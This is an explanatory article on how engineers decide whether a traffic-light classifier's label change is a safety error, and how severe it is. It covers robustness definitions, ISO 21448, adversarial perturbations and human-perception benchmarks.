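# When a classifier's label change counts as a safety error, and how severe it is

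## What do "label change", "perturbation" and "safety error" mean?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Automated vehicles use classifiers to read traffic lights and road signs, and other software uses the labels to decide how to drive. Classifiers make mistakes, and rain, glare, blur or an alteration too small for a person to notice can also change the label they return. Engineers disagree about which of these label changes are errors and which errors matter for safety.

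A car drives towards a traffic light that stays red. The car's camera first records the light from far away, when it covers only a few pixels, and later close and clear. In the third frame, low sun shines into the lens, and in the fourth, a lorry covers half of the signal. The light is red in all four frames, but a classifier may return a different label for each.

### How scores become a label

A classifier built on a neural network computes one number, a score, for every label on its list. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, define the label as the output with the largest value. If fⱼ(x) stands for the score of label j on image x, the label is whichever j makes fⱼ(x) largest. The size of its lead plays no part. Invented scores for the four frames show what follows from this:

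| Frame | Red | Yellow | Green | Off or unknown | Label | Share of top label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far away | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.2 | Green | 31% |
| Clear | 6.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Red | 97% |
| Glare | 2.1 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Yellow | 44% |
| Half hidden | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.0 | Off or unknown | 44% |

The last column comes from softmax, a common formula that exponentiates each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the shares add up to 100%.

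Red leads by 4.0 in the clear frame, but green leads red by only 0.1 in the distant frame. A perturbation is any change to the input, from one altered pixel to heavy fog. If it moves every score by less than half the gap between the top two, the label cannot change. In the distant frame, the label changes from green to red if green's score falls and red's rises by just over 0.05 each.

A label change means that the classifier's top-ranked label differs between an input and a perturbed version of it, whether or not either label is right. The other three frames all count as label changes when compared with the clear frame.

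Simple colour rules have the same problem at their boundaries. *AnchorReasoning* (2026), which presents a dataset of unusual driving scenes, describes a rule that classifies a lamp by the hue of its bright pixels. The red band ran up to 25 on the hue scale and the yellow band started at 20, so the two overlapped. On 11,318 hand-annotated lights, the rule confused red with green in only 0.40% to 1.34% of cases, and yellow caused most of the errors. A looser threshold for yellow detected many more of the real yellow lights but also misclassified many red lights as yellow.

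The list of labels also affects what can count as a label change. *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) includes arrows, flashing lights and pictograms among the states that a system may have to recognise, besides the three colours and "off/unknown". Deployed systems use different lists. According to *Fool the Stoplight* (2025), the classifier in Baidu's driving software Apollo has four states, and the one in the open-source system Autoware has eleven. A classifier with only four states may give the same label to two of the eleven, so a mix-up between them would not count as a label change.

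### Label change, misclassification, hazardous action, harm

These four events are easy to run together, and each can happen without the next.

A misclassification is a label that differs from the true label, which is the one the input should receive. In practice, human judges or known facts about the scene determine the true label. Huang and colleagues define an error as a disagreement between the network and a human, and do not account for mistakes by the human labellers. Such mistakes can cause a correct classification to be counted as an error. For example, *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, reports that annotators labelled a round red signal "stop left" and missed a red arrow.

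Suppose the light is red and the label changes from yellow to red when the sun goes behind a building. The label has changed without a new misclassification, because it is now correct. While the light stays red, two different labels cannot both be right, so a label change proves that at least one of them is wrong, but not which one. If the light itself turns green between the frames, both labels may be right. An unchanged label doesn't prove that the classifier is right or wrong; one that returned green for all four frames would be wrong every time.

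*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a misclassification that does not lead to a hazardous action. The network mistakes an unfamiliar road sign that orders drivers to stop for a different sign with the same order, so the car still stops.

An action can be hazardous without causing harm, as when a car runs a red light at an empty junction. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) distinguishes hazardous behaviour, such as a car failing to brake when it should, from a hazardous event, in which the behaviour occurs under conditions where it can lead to harm, such as when a stopped vehicle is ahead. Even then, the other driver may pull away in time to avoid a collision.

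A hazardous action can start without a wrong label. If engineers specify too short a following distance for a cruise control, the car will drive too close behind vehicles it has recognised correctly.

A safety error is a classifier error that can lead to harm through the system that uses the label. The definition does not specify how likely the harm must be or how the error must lead to it, and most of the disagreement is about those two questions.

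### From the camera to the brakes

Czarnecki and Kuwajima divide driving software into perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception identifies what is around the car, and tracking links those results from one frame to the next. Prediction estimates what other road users may do. Planning chooses a manoeuvre, and control turns it into steering, throttle and braking.

Traffic light perception usually begins with a map. *Traffic Light Mapping and Detection*, an early paper from Google, explains how software uses a stored map to predict where each light will appear and which movements it governs. Apollo's *Traffic Light Perception* documentation describes software that projects the mapped position into the camera image and searches a larger region around it. One network finds the lights in that region, then a "recognizer" determines their state, and a "reviser" runs last. If the first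 network finds nothing, the software marks the light as unknown and skips the recognizer and reviser.

Comparing frames helps here. Fan, Kong and colleagues argue in *Video-based Traffic Light Recognition by Rockchip RV1126 for Autonomous Driving* (2025) that single-frame methods work poorly when something blocks the light or the lighting is poor. Their network takes several consecutive frames together as input.

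The label then goes to the planner. Autoware's documented planning module takes the most reliable recognition result and generates a stop point if the colour is red. Below 2 metres per second the car stops; above that speed a further formula determines whether it may pass. The planner will therefore omit a necessary stop point if the label is wrongly green, or add an unnecessary one if it is wrongly red. Autoware's developers acknowledge that the rule depends heavily on accurate perception. The car also has little to check the label against. Lidar can detect a pedestrian that the camera misses, but, as the Google paper points out, only vision can read the state of a standard traffic light.

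A wrong label can still do no damage, for example if it lasts only a moment. Czarnecki and Kuwajima observe that a single missed detection may delay braking briefly, and the vehicle can make up for it by braking harder afterwards, but a miss that persists can end in a collision.

The other is a confidence threshold. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report for the British defence laboratory Dstl, discuss systems that treat any answer below a set confidence as uncertain and respond with a safe action, such as slowing down. On that assumption, only answers that are both wrong and confident are dangerous. With a threshold of 50%, all three wrong labels in the table above would count as uncertain. A threshold can make the system less useful, since a car that is uncertain about everything would be very safe but would never move. It also does not catch wrong answers given with high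 confidence.

Some newer systems have no separate traffic-light label to follow through the chain. Vision-language-action models take in camera images, write out their reasoning in words and produce a path for the car. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them in a simulator. At 10 to 20 metres, the written reasoning of one model, ORION, mentioned the traffic light almost every time but gave the right colour in only 54% to 70% of cases.

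The researchers then replaced the written reasoning to see whether the car's path changed. One passage of ORION's own text shortened the predicted path by 0.437 metres on average, and the same words in random order shortened it by 0.429 metres, so the change evidently did not depend on the text's meaning. By contrast, when the road was empty but the researchers planted text about a car ahead, Alpamayo v1.5 covered 20.1 metres less in 5.9 seconds. The researchers treat the size of that effect as an upper bound because the simulator was unfamiliar to Alpamayo. For models of this kind, a wrong colour in the written reasoning may or may not be related to what the car does.

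### The cause-and-effect model of ISO 21448

The car industry's standard vocabulary for how an error of this sort becomes dangerous comes from ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022). The standard covers systems whose parts work as intended but whose design or performance is still not good enough for the situation. One cause it lists is a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input, which is close to a description of the unstable label.

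The red-light example can illustrate every step of the model. Low sun shining into the camera is the triggering condition, a specific condition of the scenario that sets off the later steps. It exposes a weakness in the classifier, which performs poorly in glare. ISO calls such a weakness a functional insufficiency. It may lie in performance, as here, or in the specification, for example if the specification leaves out an uncommon road sign that the system has to handle. The classifier then outputs "green" for a red light, which is an output insufficiency. Alone or together with errors from other components, the wrong output leads the car to drive on, which is hazardous behaviour. Harm follows if there is something to hit and nobody gains control of the situation in time.

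ISO's own example runs the other way. An emergency braking system on a motorway takes a road sign for a vehicle ahead, and brakes.

*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) stresses that omissions, such as not adjusting one's speed, make up a large share of hazardous behaviour. In the paper's example, a lorry has sheets of ice on its roof. A car that keeps its usual distance behind the lorry is behaving hazardously, even though it has done nothing new. Swerving to avoid falling ice is not necessarily hazardous.

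Under ISO's definitions, a functional insufficiency contributes to hazardous behaviour or to a failure to deal with foreseeable misuse. Until someone establishes that link, the insufficiency is only "potential". On a strict reading, a weakness that often changes labels but never affects how the car drives is not a functional insufficiency. Other writers use the terms more loosely. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) explains an output insufficiency as an erroneous state of a component, such as a missed object, a ghost object or a wrongly predicted path, and Abrecht and colleagues write that output insufficiencies "may" lead to hazardous behaviour. The looser usage is more convenient for engineers who have to test a classifier before they know which car it will go into, while the strict one keeps attention on the vehicle. *Redefining Safety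 for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) interprets ISO's definition of a hazard as deliberately worded to keep that focus.

### Natural and adversarial perturbations

A natural perturbation is one that weather, light, motion, distance or the camera can produce without an attacker. An adversarial perturbation is one that somebody searched for in order to change the label. The two can't be distinguished by size, since fog can alter every pixel, and Huang and colleagues show a traffic light whose label flips when a single pixel changes. They describe the flip as green to red in the caption but as red to green in the text. The direction doesn't matter under their definition of an error, but it does at a junction, where a car that mistakes green for red stops unnecessarily and one that mistakes red for green drives into crossing traffic.

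Even slight natural perturbations can lower a classifier's accuracy. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) collected 57,897 video frames in 3,139 groups, and human experts checked that the frames in each group looked alike. The natural differences within the groups lowered the classifiers' accuracy by a median of 16 percentage points on one dataset and 10 on the other. These drops occurred without any attack, though the classifiers are now old and the images were general ones, not traffic lights.

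*Fool the Stoplight* describes earlier work in which a laser beam pointed at a vehicle's camera made the software misclassify red traffic lights as green and green ones as red. Changing green to red was easier.

ISO 21448 covers weather and other effects of the surroundings but excludes cybersecurity threats, for which ISO refers readers to ISO/SAE 21434. Abrecht and colleagues nevertheless illustrate the ISO 21448 model with an adversarial patch that hides a stop sign from the network. The example is mechanically reasonable, since the planner receives the same wrong label whatever caused it. But engineers can measure how many evenings a year the sun sits low behind a given junction, and they have no such count for laser attacks, which depend on what people decide to do.

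The two kinds of perturbation also overlap more than their names suggest. Huang and colleagues keep the term "adversarial example" for historical reasons but note that it need not involve an adversary. One of their cases is a driving controller that turned left instead of right after researchers added rain to the image. They also list rotation and translation as attack methods. Someone who tries thousands of small rotations until one flips the label has found an adversarial perturbation, but driving over a pothole could produce the same rotation.

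### Six tests

There are six main proposals for deciding when a label change is a safety error, or how bad it is:

- Nearness to a correct input: every label change within a set distance of a correctly classified image is an error, which is the idea behind the property that Huang and colleagues define as local robustness.
- Human judgement: a label change is an error if people looking at the altered image would still give the original answer.
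- Cost of the confusion: each pairing of a true label with a wrong one gets a number for how bad it is.
- Effect on the vehicle's decision: a wrong label matters if the planner would have chosen a different manoeuvre with the right one.
- Contribution to the accident rate: a wrong label matters in proportion to how often it occurs where it could cause harm, and how much harm would result.
- Unlawful or dangerous behaviour: the failure is what the vehicle does on the road, such as crossing a stop line on red, whatever the classifier returned.

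## Is every label change near a correctly classified input an error?

Nearness to a correct input is the easiest of the six tests to apply, because it needs only the classifier and an image it already classifies correctly. The test comes from verification, the branch of computer science that tries to prove what programs can and cannot do. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues defined a single classification as safe if the label stays the same throughout a small neighbourhood of the original image. They had in mind scratches and changes of camera angle or lighting, and they included only changes that would not alter the label a person would give.

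### The distance-based definition

Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017), in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, put the idea into a formula. An image α is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and N(α) is the label that the network gives it. All images within distance d of α make up its neighbourhood:

η(α, k, d) = {α′ : ‖α′ − α‖ₖ ≤ d}

An adversarial example of class c is any image α′ in the neighbourhood of α for which the network N gives N(α′) = c, where c is not the original label. The network is safe at α if the neighbourhood contains no adversarial examples of any class. Targeted safety requires only that no image in the neighbourhood gets one chosen label. For a red light, the obvious choice is green. A network can have targeted safety for green at an image even if tiny changes to that image turn "red" into "yellow".

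The letter k specifies the distance measure. L₀ counts how many numbers changed, L₁ adds up the sizes of the changes, L₂ is the straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and L∞ is the largest single change. Wicker and colleagues acknowledge that the distance would ideally match how different two images look to a person, but in practice researchers use these simpler measures.

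The formula omits the idea's condition that a person would still give the same answer, so whoever chooses d has to make it small enough to exclude images that people would label differently. The formula also compares the new label with the network's own earlier answer, which may be wrong. In the distant frame of the red-light example, the classifier returned "green", so an alteration that changed the label to "red" would count as an adversarial example even though it corrected a mistake. The paper's introduction avoids this problem by describing adversarial examples as inputs that the network at first classifies correctly.

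Wicker and colleagues call the distance between an image and an adversarial example the example's "severity", with lower numbers being more worrying. Suppose a classifier mistakes a green light for a red one after two numbers in the image are changed, and a red light for a green one after six are changed. The severities are 2 and 6, so the needless stop looks worse than the drive into crossing traffic. The distance measures how easily the label changes and is unrelated to the consequences. Measuring those would require something like a confusion cost. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018), an extended version of the work, calls the traffic-light results "distances" instead of "severities".

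### Why engineers might want such a definition

With this definition, nobody has to label the altered images. A test set may hold a thousand labelled photographs, but each has an enormous number of possible neighbours, which all inherit its label. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) are mostly critical of the approach, but they describe it as a way of spreading labels to new images and add that models are difficult to evaluate automatically outside these neighbourhoods.

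The test also doesn't require a model of the vehicle, so a supplier can run it before anyone has decided which car will use the classifier or what the planner will do at a yellow light.

It can even lead to a proof that covers every image in the neighbourhood, including those nobody has tried. One route uses Lipschitz continuity, which means that the network's confidence in a class can change by at most a fixed amount, ħ, per unit of distance. If the top label leads the runner-up by g, the lead can shrink by at most 2ħ per unit, so the label cannot change within a distance of g/(2ħ). After softmax turns the invented scores into shares, red leads yellow by about 0.96 in the clear frame, and green leads red by 0.03 in the distant frame. If ħ is 0.5, the label is certain to stay the same within a distance of 0.96 in the first case and 0.03 in the second. The second guarantee is for a wrong label,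 because the distant light is really red.

Proofs for realistic networks are hard to get. Wu and colleagues tried to calculate the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which they call the maximum safe radius. Finding an adversarial example sets an upper limit on this radius, and proving that none exists within a given distance sets a lower limit. After a few rounds of computation on one handwritten digit, they had found an adversarial example at an L₂ distance of 2.84 and proved that none existed within 0.012. They had not determined whether any existed between these limits, which differ by a factor of more than 200.

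### The Nexar traffic-light experiment

Wicker and colleagues applied their definition to traffic lights. The company Nexar had released more than 18,000 dashboard-camera images for a competition, each labelled green, red or "null" (no traffic light in the picture). The winning network was more than 90% accurate. Each input was an image of 112 by 112 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 37,632 numbers in all.

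The researchers' program worked without access to the network's internals. It located visually prominent features in an image, set pixels there to extreme values and searched for the smallest set of changes that altered the label. On 1,000 images, it changed an average of 4.85 numbers per image and took about 0.3 seconds for each. Because the program altered whole pixels, this is an average of fewer than two pixels per image. In one case, changing a single pixel made the network classify a red light as green with 90% confidence.

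The researchers then tested targeted safety, with green as the target. They left out the images that the network already classified as green, and the program got the network to classify all 500 remaining images as green. It changed an average of 3.23 numbers per image, or about one pixel. Some of the 500 may have been "null" images rather than red lights. A few may also have been green lights that the network had misclassified, because the researchers sorted the images by the network's own label.

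The two averages suggest that changing a label to green, the dangerous direction, was also easier than changing it from green. Changing a label to green can't require altering fewer numbers than changing it to whichever label is easiest to reach. So if the program always found the smallest change, the 500 images not labeled green must have averaged 3.23 or less in the first test, and the 500 "green" ones at least 6.5 to bring the overall average to 4.85. Changing a label from green would then have taken about twice as many alterations as changing one to green. This comparison is rough because the searches were approximate. In the laser attacks on traffic-light software, however, green to red was the easier direction.

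The experiment showed that changing one or two pixels could change the answers of a network that had won a traffic-light competition. This historical result is about a competition entry that processed one small image at a time, and it doesn't give an error rate for the networks in today's cars.

Wicker and colleagues concede that such cases are "somewhat artificial", because a real controller would rely on additional sensors. Those sensors would help less with traffic lights, however, since lidar can't read the colour of a lamp. Comparing successive frames is a better protection, but only if the alteration loses its effect as the car moves.

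### Do the altered images survive a drive?

In 2017 researchers disagreed about whether every label change near a correctly classified input is an error. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, printed altered pictures of stop signs and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. For one type of attack on a sign detector, 32% of the alterations that had worked on the digital image failed when photographed from 0.5 metres, and 86% failed from 1.5 metres.

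The researchers also attached altered signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector once misclassified the sign as a sports ball in two frames, but otherwise it performed about equally well on altered and unaltered signs. They argued that a majority vote over recent frames would be enough to keep the car safe.

Their results varied more than the title suggests. One attack on a classifier became more effective with distance, with 70% of the alterations failing at 0.5 metres but only 22% at 1.5 metres. The detector found only 28% of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, so an attack had few correct detections to spoil.

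Wicker and colleagues responded with a printed, altered picture of traffic lights. An object detector misclassified the lights as ovens, television screens or microwaves in photographs taken from several angles and distances. The researchers concluded that this refuted the opposing claims. One printed picture is a counterexample to the claim that such alterations never survive changes in angle and distance, but it can't show how often they do, and it wasn't tested from a moving car.

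Later work showed that alterations can keep fooling a classifier as the viewpoint changes. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced a method called Expectation Over Transformation, in which the attacker simulates many views of an object, from different angles and distances, and looks for an alteration that works well on average across all of them. Researchers used it to make solid objects that classifiers got wrong from a wide range of viewpoints. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), which uses the method as background for attacks on road signs, recounts that some researchers had dismissed physical attacks as infeasible before the method showed otherwise. A survey, *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), describes further attacks that withstand large changes in the camera's distance and angle.

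Three of the four sceptics, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, soon built such signs themselves. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), they filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and used 12 of the films to design a pattern that would hide the sign from the detector throughout an approach. A tiny change was enough to hide the sign in a single image, but a pattern that worked across a whole approach had to be large and obvious, and a printed one had to be more extreme still. Of three printed signs, two fooled the detector only occasionally, and the third, which had the most extreme pattern, fooled it more often.

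The alterations that last long enough to affect a moving car tend to be large, so a test that uses the distance-based definition and is limited to small distances will miss them.

### When the true label changes too

If the true label stays the same everywhere within distance d of a correctly classified input, any change of label within that distance is a misclassification. But an alteration can also change what the picture shows, and then the classifier is wrong if it keeps the old label.

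Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, gave this second kind of error a definition. They compare the classifier D with an "oracle" o, which always returns the true label and in practice is a person. An alteration that leaves o's answer unchanged is a "nuisance" change, and one that alters o's answer is a "semantic" change. An invariance-based error occurs when o(x) ≠ o(x′) but D(x) = D(x′): the true label is different and the classifier's label is not. For an image that the classifier gets right at first, there are four possibilities:

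| | Classifier's label changes | Classifier's label stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **True label stays the same** | Error: one altered pixel turns "red" into "green" | Correct: the label is "red" before and after a faint haze |
| **True label changes** | Correct if the new label is the new true one: the light turns red and the label becomes "red" | Invariance-based error: the light turns red and the label stays "green" |

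A test that counts every nearby label change as an error detects the mistake in the top left cell but misses the one in the bottom right. It also counts the correct answer in the bottom left as an error if the change in the scene falls within d.

Jacobsen and colleagues showed that a picture can change greatly without changing a classifier's output. They built a network that could also run backwards, from its internal numbers to a picture. Only some of those numbers affected the label. They took these from one photograph and the rest from another, then ran the network backwards on the combined set. The resulting picture resembled the second photograph, but the network gave it the same confidence in each of 1,000 classes as it had given the first. They did not limit the size of the alteration, so this result alone does not undermine a rule about small distances.

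In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for the same errors in images of handwritten digits, within the distances researchers were using as safety limits. Their program took a digit, found the most similar image of a different digit after small shifts and rotations, and altered the first to resemble the second. One of the team also altered 50 digits by hand.

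Forty people then labelled altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a label and it differed from the original one. When the program could change any pixels but had to keep their number low, it succeeded on 55 of 100 digits, changing an average of about 26 of the 784 pixels. When it could change every pixel by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, it succeeded on 37 of 100. The researcher working by hand under the same limit succeeded on 88%. With a limit of 0.3, the program succeeded on 21% and the researcher on 26%. The people labelled unaltered digits reliably, with all of them agreeing on 98 out of 100.

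The next step was to test whether classifiers' labels changed as the human labels had. On the successful images with few changed pixels, an ordinary network's label matched the new human label 80% of the time. For networks designed or trained to resist small perturbations, the labels matched only 27% to 58% of the time.

One network in the study had a mathematical proof that, for at least 87% of the test digits, it would still return the original label after any alteration of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the program's 100 altered digits with that limit, the network returned the original label 96% of the time. It matched the people's labels only 63% of the time, and only 12% of the time on the digits altered by hand. The proof was correct, but the original label was often no longer right after the alteration.

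### Why training for stability can make a classifier ignore real changes

The cause lies in what such training rewards. Tramèr and colleagues give the usual quantity that engineers try to make small, the robust error:

average over (x, y) of max { 1 if f(x + Δ) ≠ y, otherwise 0 }, over all Δ with ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the classifier, x is an image with label y, Δ is an alteration and ε is the largest distance allowed. The formula compares the classifier's answer for every altered image with y, the original label. If an alteration within the limit turns a 3 into a 5, the formula counts the answer "5" as an error.

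A smaller ε doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because harmless changes can be larger than meaningful ones. The following calculation uses an invented image the size of Nexar's, in which each lamp of a distant traffic light covers only three pixels.

| Alteration | Numbers changed (L₀) | Straight-line distance (L₂) | Largest change (L∞) | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint haze raises every number by 0.02 | 37,632 | 3.9 | 0.02 | Same |
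| Reflection beside the road turns 100 pixels from black to white | 300 | 17.3 | 1 | Same |
| Light turns from green to red: 3 pixels go dark, 3 light up | 6 | 2.4 | 1 | Changes |

In straight-line distance, the haze is farther from the original than the signal change is. If engineers train the classifier to keep its label up to a distance of 3.9 to cover the haze, they also train it to keep labeling the light "green" when it turns red. Under L∞, the haze is smaller than the signal change, but the reflection is just as large. L₀ does worst because it makes the signal change by far the smallest of the three.

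Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure that gets all such cases right is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With such a measure, images with the same true label would always be closer to each other than to images with a different label, so a program could label any new image correctly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

Ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal the problem, because the test images are as tidy as the training images. In the researchers' digit dataset, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to whether a digit is an 8, and small changes to the image hardly affect that number. A network can rely on such clues and do well until someone draws an unusual digit. Training on shifted and rotated digits made the networks agree with people more often, but those trained to resist large perturbations still did worse than an ordinary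 network.

The extreme case is a classifier that gives every picture the same label. No perturbation can change its answer, as *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) points out. A traffic-light classifier that always returned "green" would pass the nearness test at every green light, for any d.

Engineers can reduce both kinds of error to some extent. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) tested an ordinary network that matched people's labels on 80.0% of the digits that Tramèr and colleagues had altered by hand, but classified none of a set of ordinary adversarial examples correctly. Training for stability raised accuracy on the adversarial examples to 88.9% but lowered it on the hand-altered digits to 57.9%. Training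 on both kinds of image gave 79.0% on the adversarial examples and 71.0% on the hand-altered digits.

The combined training needed people to label the altered digits. When the researchers instead trained the ordinary network on those digits with their original labels, its accuracy on normal digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9%. One advantage of the distance-based definition was that nobody had to label new images, but this no longer holds once alterations can change the true label.

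The evidence for this trade-off comes mainly from handwritten digits, the only image task on which researchers had made labels stable over large distances from an input at the time of the 2020 study. Tramèr and colleagues expect the same trade-off in any collection of photographs that contains small objects, because a small alteration is enough to hide one. A distant traffic light looks very small in a photograph, so the concern probably applies there too, but these experiments did not measure how strongly.

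### A light that changes and a lamp that disappears

Suppose a traffic light turns from green to red as a car approaches. The frames just before and after the change may be almost identical apart from the lamps, but their true labels differ. A classifier that still returns "green" for the second frame makes an invariance-based error, which is also the dangerous mistake for the car. If the classifier correctly switches to "red", the distance-based definition may count the switch as a failure, depending on d. An engineer who applies that definition to video therefore has to know when the signal changed and exclude pairs of frames that span that moment.

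A red light that becomes completely hidden behind a lorry is harder to place in the table. If the true label is the actual state of the signal, it is still "red", and a classifier that switches to "off or unknown" has made an error in the top left cell. If the true label is what a person could tell from this one picture, it has become "unknown", and a classifier that keeps returning "red" is wrong. Tramèr and colleagues allow their oracle to reject pictures that nobody can label, and they exclude those pictures from their definition of an invariance-based error. That works for digits, but a car still has to act when the light is hidden.

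For a classifier that processes one frame at a time, "unknown" is the more sensible true label, because a hidden red light looks the same as a hidden green one and the signal may change behind the lorry. It can still be reasonable for software that uses earlier frames to treat the light as red. Engineers have to write down which convention they chose before they count errors, because that choice determines whether a given output is correct.

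### Does a small-distance rule need a realistic scenario?

Even if the true label stays the same, it may be unclear how the altered image would arise in practice. Gilmer and colleagues raised this objection to more than fifty papers on defences against small perturbations. Many of these papers presented the work as a matter of security, which implies an attacker with a reason to make only small changes. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system in which an attacker would need the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example.

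Their main example is the stop sign. Someone who wants cars not to detect it can put a bag over it or knock it down. This takes no knowledge of machine learning, and it works from every angle and in any light. The wind also blows signs over, so designers of automated vehicles must deal with missing signs anyway.

They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker alters nothing and waits for an ordinary picture that the classifier gets wrong. Even the Nexar winner, which was more than 90% accurate, misread some unaltered pictures. Many defences against small perturbations make this attack easier because they increase the number of ordinary errors.

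The objection is about attackers, but a version of it also applies to natural perturbations. Weather doesn't turn exactly one pixel from dark to bright. A faulty camera sensor might, and engineers who suspect this can find out how often sensors fail that way and test for it. Without such a cause, a label change produced by altering one pixel is hard to connect to anything that happens on a road.

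Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with part of this in a separate passage. He argued that the standard test images are not a faithful sample of real conditions either, and that an attacker who finds one predictable error can exploit it repeatedly, however rare it is among ordinary pictures. The right balance depends on how often attackers are present. The paper reproduces a comparison in which a network trained to resist small perturbations was a better choice than an ordinary one only if attackers using a specified method were present at least 7.1% of the time, which would be a very high rate for a classifier that reads traffic lights all day.

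Goodfellow also defends the study of small perturbations as basic research that may later help with security. Researchers originally hoped that small distances would be an easy practice problem whose solution would carry over to harder ones. Goodfellow acknowledges that this has not happened so far, and that the best solutions work for the distance they were designed for but seem not to generalise. Jacobsen and colleagues, despite their results on invariance, likewise call resistance to small perturbations "a useful benchmark task".

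This claim is weaker than the one in the definition and easier to defend. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues had already suggested in 2016 that engineers could show the adversarial examples they find to human testers, or use them to retrain the network. A label change within distance d is then a reason for a person to check whether the original label still fits the picture. Experiments with people are needed to find the limit of the human-tolerated range, which is how large d can get before people's own answers get worse.

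## How much natural change should a classifier withstand?

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, ran experiments of this kind and based a rule on them: if a change to an image does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the machine's. The rule replaces the distance d, which engineers choose, with a limit measured on people. People can still recognise a car through a lot of frost, blur or noise, so the rule requires much more than stability against one altered pixel.

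### Measuring visible change

To measure frost, blur and brightness on one scale, the researchers used two existing formulas for perceived image quality. The settings of image-editing software wouldn't provide such a scale, because the same increase in brightness can make a car easier to see in a dark photograph but hide it in a pale one. The researchers also rejected simple pixel distances, which match human perception poorly.

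The first, VSNR (visual signal-to-noise ratio), gives infinity if a person could not see the difference between two pictures. The second, VIF (visual information fidelity), estimates how much of the original's visual information survives in the altered version. A VIF of 1 means perfect quality, and a value above 1 means that the alteration improved the picture. The visible change Δᵥ between an original x and an altered version x′ is then:

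Δᵥ(x, x′) = 0, if VSNR(x, x′) = ∞ or VIF(x, x′) > 1

Δᵥ(x, x′) = 1 − VIF(x, x′), otherwise

If fog reduces the VIF of a photograph of a red light to 0.3, the visible change is 0.7. A poster by Hu, Marsso and colleagues on the same work gives examples with artificial frost. A visible change of 0.005 is minimal, the picture is still recognisable at 0.71, and people can't recognise it at 0.96.

The scale works for alterations that weaken the picture or add noise to it. It does not cover rotation and other geometric changes, as Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in a larger follow-up, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*. It also gives one number for the whole picture, so a patch of glare that hides a distant traffic light but leaves the rest untouched may barely change that number. Measuring only a crop around the light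 would reduce that problem.

To decide which alterations to test, Hu and colleagues used CV-HAZOP, a checklist of things that can go wrong between the light source and the camera. They called an alteration "safety-related" if it could produce one of the hazardous effects on the list. The term is therefore based on how a picture can go bad and indicates little about how much harm would follow. Of 50 alterations in two software libraries, 45 qualified, and the researchers tested eight.

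### The two requirements

Let f be the classifier and f* the true label. The first requirement, correctness preservation, is about accuracy. Write m for the share of images on which f agrees with f*, and t₁ for the largest visible change that leaves people's accuracy intact. The requirement is:

m(altered images with Δᵥ ≤ t₁) ≥ m(original images)

Accuracy on the altered images must not be lower than on the originals. Checking this takes true labels, which cost money.

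The second requirement, prediction preservation, is about label changes and needs no true labels. Write s for the share of image pairs on which f gives the original and the altered version the same label, and t₂ for the largest visible change that leaves people's consistency intact:

s(pairs with Δᵥ ≤ t₂) ≥ s(pairs with Δᵥ ≤ ε)

The right-hand side uses the pairs with the smallest visible changes as its baseline, and ε marks the upper end of that group. Comparing each original with itself instead would always give 100%, which may be more than any classifier can manage on altered images. When the researchers measured people, the group was the 5% of pairs with the least visible change.

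The two requirements detect different problems. A classifier can be equally accurate before and after the change but get different pictures right. It can also give pictures the same labels as before even though many of those labels are wrong.

### Where people's answers start to get worse

About 2,000 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then a pattern of visual noise, and had to choose "car" or "not car". For each of the eight alterations, the researchers used 1,000 pairs of original and altered photographs and had five people label every picture. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. This produced 40,000 answers on altered pictures and 40,000 on originals.

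The researchers then sorted the pairs by visible change, smoothed the results and looked for the point at which people did significantly worse. These points mark the end of the human-tolerated range:

| Alteration | Limit for correctness (t₁) | Limit for prediction (t₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
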